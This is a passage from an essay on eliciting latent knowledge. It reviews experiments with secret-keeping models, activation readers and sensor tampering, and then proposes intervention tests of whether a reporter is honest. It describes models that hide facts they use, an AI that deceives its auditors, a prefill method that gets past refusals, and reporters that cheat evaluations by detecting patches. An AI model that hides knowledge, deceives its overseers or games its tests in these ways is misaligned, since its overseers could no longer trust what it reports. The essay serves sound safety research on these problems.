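Roger and colleagues fine-tuned a small code model to predict the readings, so it is a predictor in the ELK sense. The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones, including about 2,000 in which all the readings looked right but the diamond was gone. The methods being tested could use the readings but not information about whether the diamond was really there. The researchers then took pairs of programs whose readings all looked right, one with a diamond and one without, and measured how often a method gave the higher score to the program with the diamond.

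In every scored program, an observer who trusted the readings would believe that the diamond was present. Her belief therefore stays constant while the diamond's presence varies, so the score comes close to the truth condition. But it compares different programs and doesn't intervene in any one of them.

Several methods used probes on the predictor. One removed all linear information about whether the readings looked right, then fitted a probe to the trusted programs. Another learned to recognise programs whose readings disagreed with one another, on the theory that fully successful tampering would produce the same signs. On the vault, four methods beat simple fine-tuning. Roger and colleagues say in one place that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but in another that all four came close.

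They also tested the methods on other kinds of data. In one set of stories, an AI had to earn a certain profit and sometimes deceived its auditors instead. Some probes fitted to the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so they ranked faked profits above real ones more often than not. On a set of programs that might be incorrect, simple fine-tuning beat the more elaborate methods.

Roger and colleagues also left out of the vault scoring any program in which the diamond is still there but at least one reading would have looked right without it. In the scored programs, a missing diamond therefore always goes with tampering, and a reporter that only detects tampering can score as well as one that detects diamonds. They did this deliberately, because either detector could help to remove an AI's incentive to tamper. But the excluded programs combine a diamond with a tampered sensor, which the two-part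 test requires and the toy vault never produces. These programs make up half of the generated data, so a later experiment could easily include them.

### Models with planted secrets

Later experiments have moved on to models that use a fact while denying that they know it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds:

- One gives hints about a secret word, as in the game Taboo, but never says the word.
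- Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as strings of characters, and won't reveal what it says.
- The last answers questions as if it knew the user's gender, but claims not to know it.

A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess each secret. In the baseline trials, it saw only a prompt and the secret-keeping model's response. In other trials, it also received clues from that model's activations, such as the words a middle layer already gave high probability. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same kinds of clue from the model before it had learned the secret.

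On ordinary prompts, clues from the secret-keeping model helped the auditor in most settings. Clues from the original model sometimes misled the auditor, and they helped only with the encoded instruction, because the original model could already decode some Base64.

When the prompts demanded the secret outright, the best methods were ones in which the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. These methods didn't look inside the model. With the completed replies, the auditor was right over 90% of the time about the encoded instruction and the user's gender, though it did much worse on the Taboo word. Starting the reply gets past a refusal, but a human simulator doesn't refuse, and if someone started its reply with "The diamond is", it would presumably continue with what the owner believes.

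Methods that used activations did less well on these prompts, partly because a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret was active in only some of the runs. A researcher looking for the diamond in a predictor has the same problem if she examines the predictor when nothing depends on the diamond.

In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models only on secret-related examples, which left such strong traces of the secret in the activations that the internal methods looked unrealistically effective. They fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples. Anyone who plants a diamond or a human error in a network should probably do the same.

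The gender models come in a female and a male version, and both deny knowing the answer. Comparing them is a rough version of the truth condition, because the fact differs between them while the visible answer stays the same. The researchers changed the fact by training another model, which could also have changed other things. They could not check the belief condition because no one in the experiment has a false belief for a reporter to copy.

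### Models that read another model's activations

A probe answers one question, whereas ARC's reporter is supposed to answer any question in words. The nearest existing systems are trained with a method called *LatentQA*, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. Researchers give a target model a prompt that sets up some trait, such as a persona, and save the activations. A commercial language model writes questions and answers about the trait, and a second model, the reader, learns to answer the questions from the activations. According to the survey, whether what the reader learns carries over to other kinds of question is an open problem.

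Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of tasks. They started with a copy of the target model and used about a million examples. Some asked about instructions given to the target, some were yes-or-no questions about a text ("Is this statement true?"), and some required the reader to predict the words before or after the place where the researchers had recorded the activations. To give the reader an activation **v**, they added it to the reader's own activation **h** at a placeholder in the question, scaled to the same length:

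new activation = **h** + |**h**| · **v**/|**v**|

Karvonen and colleagues tried the readers on the secret-keeping models, although they had not trained the readers on activations from any fine-tuned model. The reader named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For the encoded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%. They also gave the readers the difference between a model's activations before and after it had learned a behavior such as giving risky financial advice, and asked what had changed. Across all four tasks, the best readers matched or beat every earlier method that used activations, and on three they matched or beat methods of any kind.

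These are good results for recovering facts that a target model doesn't state unprompted. But people or other language models could answer all of the training questions. Like ARC's reporter, a reader could learn more than one way of producing those answers.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested one of these ways in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). Earlier studies had asked readers to name facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, using only activations from a text that mentioned the country or athlete. Li and colleagues asked the same questions of a model that received the text instead of the activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of fact. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without training the model to read activations.

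| What answers the question | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained with LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model that sees only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave the readers no advantage over the text. A trained reader isn't given the text, but it might reconstruct the text from the activations. To check whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the text from the activations, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary model. This method averaged 0.64 with Llama 3, as good as the trained reader. In a further experiment, the reader had information that the target model lacked, and it often answered from that information.

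A reader that works this way is built like a human simulator, except that it uses its own inference instead of the owner's. If it reasons well, it may be mistaken for a direct translator, as a simulation of the diligent observer would be, but it will still be wrong about anything the predictor has worked out that the reader can't work out itself.

The criticism applies only partly to the activation oracles. The Taboo word appears nowhere in the prompt, so reconstructing the prompt doesn't reveal it. But the encoded instruction does appear there, and the reader for that task started as a copy of a model that can already decode some Base64, so it could have reconstructed the code and decoded it itself. Karvonen and colleagues say that nobody can recover these secrets from the prompt alone, but the small signal that Cywiński and colleagues found in the original model gives some reason to doubt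 this.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that text reconstruction makes such readers hard to evaluate, and identifies faults in the LatentQA conversations and in the task of predicting nearby words. Its remedies include better conversations, activations from several layers and positions, text that the target model wrote itself, and a stronger signal when inserting the activations. These changes may well produce readers that are better at reading the target model, but those readers may also be better at reconstructing text. To separate these two abilities, a researcher would have to change what the target model has worked out without changing the text, as the truth condition requires.

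### Changing the described evaluator

Harris and colleagues, who train models with descriptions of the evaluator, rely on behaviour alone. In their experiment with one-digit sums, a model trained with descriptions that matched the rewards accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time. As a control, they shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched. The rate was then 47.6%, about the same as for a model trained with no descriptions. The improvement therefore depends on what the descriptions mean, not on the extra text.

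In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on slanted political articles, each labeled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Its answers were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels and 49.4% when the labels were shuffled. The original model, before this training, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop seen without them. The grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

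The experiments also varied the description of the evaluator while keeping the sums the same. The more suggestible the described evaluator was, the more wrong answers the model accepted. Because the model answers as the described evaluator would, it fails a version of the belief condition by design. Developers would be relying on the model's representation of an ideal evaluator to match the truth. The experiments didn't examine whether that representation depended on any internal variable for the truth.

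### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines a known world, a known human error, located variables for both, and an intervention on each. The Python vault is a good place to start because the truth is always available and the predictor can be small. Roger and colleagues used a model with 350 million parameters. Readers are also cheap to train, since Karvonen and colleagues needed only 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model of 8 billion. The experiment could run as follows:

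1. *Write the owner as a program.* She sees the actions and the three readings, and recognises half of the possible tampering tricks. If she spots one, she works out what really happened. Otherwise she believes that the diamond is present only if all three readings look right. Some of the tricks she misses should hide a theft, and others should spoil a reading while the diamond is still there, so that she makes mistakes in both directions.
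2. *Train the predictor.* Add a scale that the owner can't see, and a log that records whether she calls the guards, which she does when she thinks the diamond is gone. Train the predictor to forecast the readings, the scale and the log on 40,000 programs, with 10,000 for each combination of diamond and belief. Mix in ten times as much unrelated code.
3. *Train the reporters.* Use 5,000 programs without tampering, in which the owner is always right. Include linear probes, larger networks and activation oracles, and repeat the training with ten random seeds, since both Farquhar and Harris found results that depended on the seed.
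4. *Build controls by hand.* These should include a direct translator, a "D or T" reporter and two human simulators. One simulator reads the predictor's variable for the owner's belief. The other recovers the actions and readings from the activations and runs the owner's program on them.
5. *Locate the variables before examining any reporter.* On programs set aside for this purpose, find directions in the predictor for the diamond, the tampering, the readings and the owner's belief. Changing the diamond alone should change the forecast for the scale and leave the guards alone. Changing the belief alone should do the opposite. Random directions of the same length should do neither.
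6. *Intervene.* Copy one variable from another program, at or before the layer that the reporter reads. Restore the original values of the variables that should stay fixed, and record the answer. With 1,000 trials for each intervention, the sampling error is at most about 3 percentage points.

The table gives the expected results for the hand-built reporters, using only programs in which the owner recognises no tricks:

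| Intervention | Direct translator | Simulator that reads the belief variable | Simulator that runs the owner's program | "D or T" reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering is on; change the diamond only | changes | stays | stays | stays |
| Change the owner's belief only | stays | changes | stays | stays |
| Change the readings and let her belief follow | stays | changes | changes | stays |
| Diamond is absent; switch tampering on and let the readings and her belief follow | stays | changes | changes | changes |

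The second row alone would not be enough to check the belief condition. A reporter that runs its own simulation of the owner does not use the predictor's variable for her belief, so changing that variable does not change its answer. The researcher also has to change the readings to catch such a reporter.

If the hand-built reporters don't behave as expected in at least 90% of trials, the located variables or the patches are wrong, and the researcher should correct them before judging a trained reporter. She should also score the direction of each change, so that a reporter that answers at random doesn't pass.

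The researcher can then compare each trained reporter's results with its answers on programs where the owner is wrong. In this artificial vault, those answers reveal which reporters simulate the owner. Developers of a real system wouldn't have those answers, so the researcher should repeat the test under their conditions. She would start only from programs without tampering and use no true labels for programs with tampering. She would have to find the diamond variable from its relations to the forecasts for the readings, the scale and the guards, as a theory of structural resemblance recommends.

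The most important results of this repetition would be how often the variable she finds from its relations has the same effects as the one she found with true labels, and how often her verdict on a reporter correctly predicts its answer when the diamond is gone but the owner believes it is safe. She should compare both rates with those for a randomly chosen variable, then repeat the experiment without the scale to see how much the results depended on a sensor that nobody had tampered with.

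## Whether a direct reporter is an honest one

Developers who find that a reporter is direct will probably want to call it honest. An honest person says what she believes, even if she is mistaken. The two-part test resembles this standard in one way, because it compares the reporter's answer with the predictor's variable for the diamond, not with the diamond itself.

Suppose the camera has a fault that sometimes makes it show an empty pedestal. A thief takes the diamond while the camera is working normally, but the predictor wrongly represents the diamond as still there but hidden by the fault. It forecasts an empty pedestal, which is what the camera shows, so training on footage doesn't correct the mistake. The direct translator reads the predictor's variable for the diamond and falsely answers "present". The human simulator answers "absent" because the owner would believe the video. That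 answer is right by luck, since it isn't based on the predictor's variable for the diamond.

Calling a reporter honest in the full sense involves four separate claims:

1. An internal state represents the fact in question, such as whether the diamond is present.
2. The system believes what that state represents.
3. The state causes the reporter's answer.
4. The system gives the answer in order to inform the person who asked.

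Theories of structural resemblance bear on the first claim, and interventions bear on the third. The second and fourth need other evidence.

Asking the system to explain itself would not provide that evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. It might rely on a candidate's race and still write an acceptable justification. They cite work by Zhou and Joachims showing how easy it is to justify a model's decisions in ways that don't reflect how the model reached them. In the vault, people can judge a written explanation, like any other answer, only by how it looks, and a human simulator could write the one that the owner would find convincing. Developers would therefore want a test that examines the inside of the network.

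### From representing a fact to believing it

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of a model's inputs:

- *Information:* a probe can read the property from the activations.
- *Use:* the model uses this information in its task. If a researcher removes it from an activation and leaves other information alone, the output gets worse.
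- *Misrepresentation:* an activation can be wrong about an input. If it is, correcting it makes the output better.

The first criterion is easy to meet. Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property. Over the 100 toy episodes, uncertainty about the diamond is 1 bit, and knowing the owner's belief removes 0.40 bits of it. Over the 80 untampered episodes, the uncertainty is 0.95 bits, and knowing her belief removes all of it. A variable for her belief therefore carries information about the diamond, so the researcher has to rely on the other two criteria.

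Harding limits these criteria to parts of a system. In one of her examples, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb. This could explain the error without implying that BERT has beliefs about waltzes. The first of the four claims can therefore be true of a state even if the second is not.

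The criterion of use can give the wrong result when a reporter lies. Suppose a reporter reads the variable for the diamond and always gives the opposite answer, so it is wrong in all 100 episodes. If the researcher removes the information and the reporter has to guess, it will be right about half the time. Removing the information has made its answers more accurate, so by the standard of truth it was not using the information. Harding's framework allows other standards, such as success at deceiving, but a researcher who only suspects a lie may not know which one to apply.

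Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) avoids this by dropping the link to success. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but he is still using a map. Similarly, the lying reporter still uses its representation of the diamond. This version seems better for studying honesty, because a reliable liar needs accurate information about the facts it misreports. Yetman takes no position on whether such representations are beliefs.

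Herrmann and Levinstein address that step directly. They look for an internal mark that tags a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four standards for calling such a mark belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy:* the marks are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence:* the marks agree across rewordings, negations and combinations such as "A and B".
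- *Uniformity:* the same way of reading the marks works for different subjects.
- *Use:* the model relies on the marks in the way one relies on beliefs.

No single standard is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained only for accuracy. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also not enough, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

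The same problem can arise for all four standards in the vault, because a variable for what the owner believes can meet them all. The variable is accurate on the 80 untampered episodes. It is coherent if her beliefs are coherent, and uniform if the predictor stores them all in the same format. A human simulator that reads the variable uses it for every answer. A researcher who applied the standards only to the reporter could therefore conclude that the system believes whatever the owner believes.

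A researcher can do better by applying the standard of use to the predictor's other work. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that advises someone leaving the house in the rain to take an umbrella. If a researcher pushes the model's mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it used the mark as a belief. Likewise, if the predictor in the vault uses its variable for the diamond as a belief, setting that variable to its correct value should improve the forecasts for the scale and for a later appraisal. A state that affects only the reporter's answer looks more like a decision about what to say than a belief.

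Requiring uniformity creates the opposite risk of denying a belief that exists. A predictor that stores the diamond's location and the guard's loyalty in quite different formats might fail this standard but still have a belief about the diamond. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence that the direction for truth in language models differs even between positive and negative statements about cities. They allow that a model could track the truth piecemeal, and they call uniformity a pragmatic standard because it makes beliefs easier for people to find.

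### Objections to talk of belief

Some critics think language models cannot have beliefs. Murray Shanahan has argued that a basic model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but humans still track the truth about many things. The reply seems right, although it only leaves open the possibility that a particular model has beliefs.

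The usual way of measuring belief also doesn't transfer to AI systems. Economists can measure a person's belief in a statement by paying her according to the probability *x* she announces for it. If she receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² when the statement is true and 1 − *x*² when it is false, she expects to earn most by announcing the probability she actually gives it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

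If training rewards replace the money in a bet, the best number to announce depends on how the bet is settled. Suppose the predictor assigns a 10% chance to the diamond being present and a 100% chance to the owner labeling the episode "present". The best number is 0.1 if the hidden scale settles the bet, and 1 if her label does. Training a reporter on her labels uses the label to settle the bet, so it rewards the reporter for predicting her labels.

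*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) starts from outputs instead. It tests whether a hidden state of belief predicts a model's answers in one-off decision problems, and finds that attributing beliefs can be a useful abstraction. It also notes that MASK, an evaluation of lying, presupposes such beliefs, because an answer is a lie only relative to what the model believes. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept its results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. For ELK, the bigger problem is that a human simulator's answers would also fit a coherent set of beliefs, namely the owner's, so an evaluation that inferred the simulator's beliefs from its answers would find no lies.

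### Answering in order to inform

Herrmann and Levinstein leave communicative intent aside. They observe that having more true beliefs would help a model whether it aimed to tell the truth or to deceive, so finding its beliefs doesn't reveal its purpose. The two-part test doesn't reveal this either. A system might answer truthfully about the diamond only to gain the owner's trust. It might also mislead her with true answers, for instance by saying that the diamond is on its pedestal while a robber carries off the pedestal with the diamond on it.

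The owner may not need to know the purpose of an answer, because she can act on it if her question is specific and the answer depends on the right variable. Partly for this reason, Christiano and colleagues chose a problem whose questions concern objective facts about the outside world, rather than what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying".

A reporter's purpose matters more for answers that nobody has tested. A system that tells the truth only to earn trust may stop when it would gain more by lying. A linear probe that copies one variable has no purpose of its own, so we could call it reliable, as we would a thermometer, but calling it honest would be misleading.

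### Verdicts on single answers

An average score can mislead, because a reporter can be direct about the diamond but not the guard, or in some episodes but not others. If a reporter is direct in 990 of 1,000 trials, the other 10 may be the trials with undetectable tampering.

Harding's criteria suggest how to judge answers one at a time. She argues that a single activation carries information only as part of a pattern across many inputs, because we need the pattern to decode it. But she defines use for each input separately. So the claim that a state represents the diamond is about the predictor's behaviour across many episodes, but we can judge for each answer whether that state caused it.

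The researcher could run a check whenever the reporter answers. She reverses the variable for the diamond, holds all the observations fixed, and sees whether the answer changes. In the toy vault this would give:

| Reporter | 80 untampered episodes | 20 tampered episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | answer changes; original answer right | answer changes; original answer right |
| Human simulator | answer stays; original answer right | answer stays; original answer wrong |
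| "D or T" reporter | answer changes; original answer right | answer stays; original answer wrong |

The check flags the "D or T" reporter in exactly the 20 episodes where the reporter is wrong, and the researcher doesn't need labels for those episodes.

This partly solves the problem of the "D or T₂" reporter. Otherwise, the researcher could expose that reporter only by finding tampering that nobody understands and switching it on. During a real attack, the thief has already switched the tampering on, so the researcher only has to reverse D and see that the answer stays the same.

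The check still requires her to find the variable for the diamond, which she could then read without the reporter. It is mainly useful for warning her about a reporter that she also uses for other questions. If the reporter fails the check on the diamond, she has good reason to distrust its other answers, but passing is weaker evidence that she can trust them, because the reporter may treat other questions differently.

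### When one network predicts and reports

ARC's design adds a reporter to a predictor, so a researcher can study the predictor first. In a chat model, the same layers work out the facts and compose the reply, so the reporter and predictor share all their parameters. Christiano and colleagues were wary of such sharing in 2021 because it might favour imitation of humans. They also worried that large language models might become less comprehensible as they improved, making it increasingly unclear whether the models were using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

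This makes it easy to mistake a state that represents the model's report for one that represents a fact. Near its last layer, the network must have some state that determines the next word. If the researcher changes this state from "present" to "absent", the answer changes and the model appears to meet the truth condition, even though she has changed only what it is about to say.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark that is open to this worry. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false, altered its activations along a suspected truth direction, and measured the probabilities it gave to the words "True" and "False". Worse performance after the change is evidence that the model uses the direction, but by itself it is also consistent with the direction representing the word "True".

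Timing can help separate the two. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how different sciences talk about representation, points out that one part of a system can use information in another part only if that information can influence it. In a language model, information passes from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier words to later ones. A state that appears only after the model has computed its answer can't have caused that answer.

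The researcher could therefore change the diamond's state while the model is reading about the vault, before any question is asked. She could then ask where the diamond is, what the scale will show and whether to call the police. If all three answers change appropriately, she has probably changed something the model treats as a fact. The method will miss facts that the model works out only when a question requires them, as Prakash and colleagues found with characters' beliefs.

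### Training a reporter to pass

Developers with a good test will be tempted to train reporters on it. Suppose they train 1,000 reporters, of which 300 are direct, and the test passes all 300 but rejects 95% of the other 700. The remaining 35 also pass, so a reporter that passes has about a 90% chance of being direct.

The developers then train the 665 rejected reporters until they pass too. Suppose a fifth of these become direct and the rest learn to get around the test. There are now 433 direct reporters instead of 300, but the test can no longer tell them apart from the others, because all 1,000 pass. A reporter that passes has only a 43% chance of being direct.

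A reporter could get around the test by detecting the patch, as with the altered signal in the contest entry. For example, it could detect that the copied activations don't fit the rest of the network's state. It would then pass every patched trial by reading the variable for the diamond, but simulate the owner in the 100 ordinary episodes and be wrong in 20 of them.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that a bad reporter could always cheat their checks for consistency across inputs, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

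The researcher can catch the patch detector by comparing a patched episode with an ordinary one in which the variables have the same values. When the diamond is absent and the camera is compromised, this reporter answers "absent" if she created the situation by patching and "present" if it arose naturally. She can use the hidden scale to find natural cases. But this comparison would also lose its value if developers trained on it, so they need to keep some checks out of training.

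Discarding reporters that fail does less harm. If developers train each replacement independently, without using the test results, one that passes still has a 90% chance of being direct. That figure is no longer reliable if they use the results to decide what to change.

### Doing without a definition of honesty

Christiano and colleagues list defining "honesty" among the problems they are not working on, along with the complexity of human values and the meaning of "agency". They expect some of these problems to come up in work on ELK, but they think such problems are much harder to solve without a concrete situation that needs a solution. Without one, they think it is also much harder to predict what a solution should look like.

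"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also argues that researchers can make progress without a definition of honesty, because current proposals fail so clearly. If a reporter says that the diamond is safe while the predictor's forecasts depend on its being gone, people can see what is wrong without a theory of honesty. The paper treats "knowledge" in the same way, with human judgment as the final arbiter. In its view, a proposal that left people debating whether the AI really knew something would be significant progress.

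This approach allows some fine distinctions. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, someone asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris", but a tiny machine that has replaced part of his brain worked out the answer and made him say it. They hold that it would be unambiguously wrong to say that Bob gave this answer because he learned it in school. They reach this verdict without defining knowledge or honesty.

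The case for a definition is stronger when developers must decide whether to accept a reporter. One clear failure is enough to reject a proposal, but when nobody can find one, only the unclear cases remain. People may disagree about whether a state in a chat model is a belief or only the start of a sentence, and they can't settle that without saying what they mean by "belief". Christiano and colleagues' goal also depends on an undefined term, since it requires that a system never give an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

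Leaving honesty undefined seems right for a search for counterexamples. A researcher reporting a test result doesn't need a definition either, because she can say which variable an answer depended on and what evidence she has that the variable represents the diamond. Developers would need one if they wanted to rely on a reporter's honesty for questions nobody had tested. They would then be relying on its beliefs and purposes, and would have to say what counts as evidence of them.
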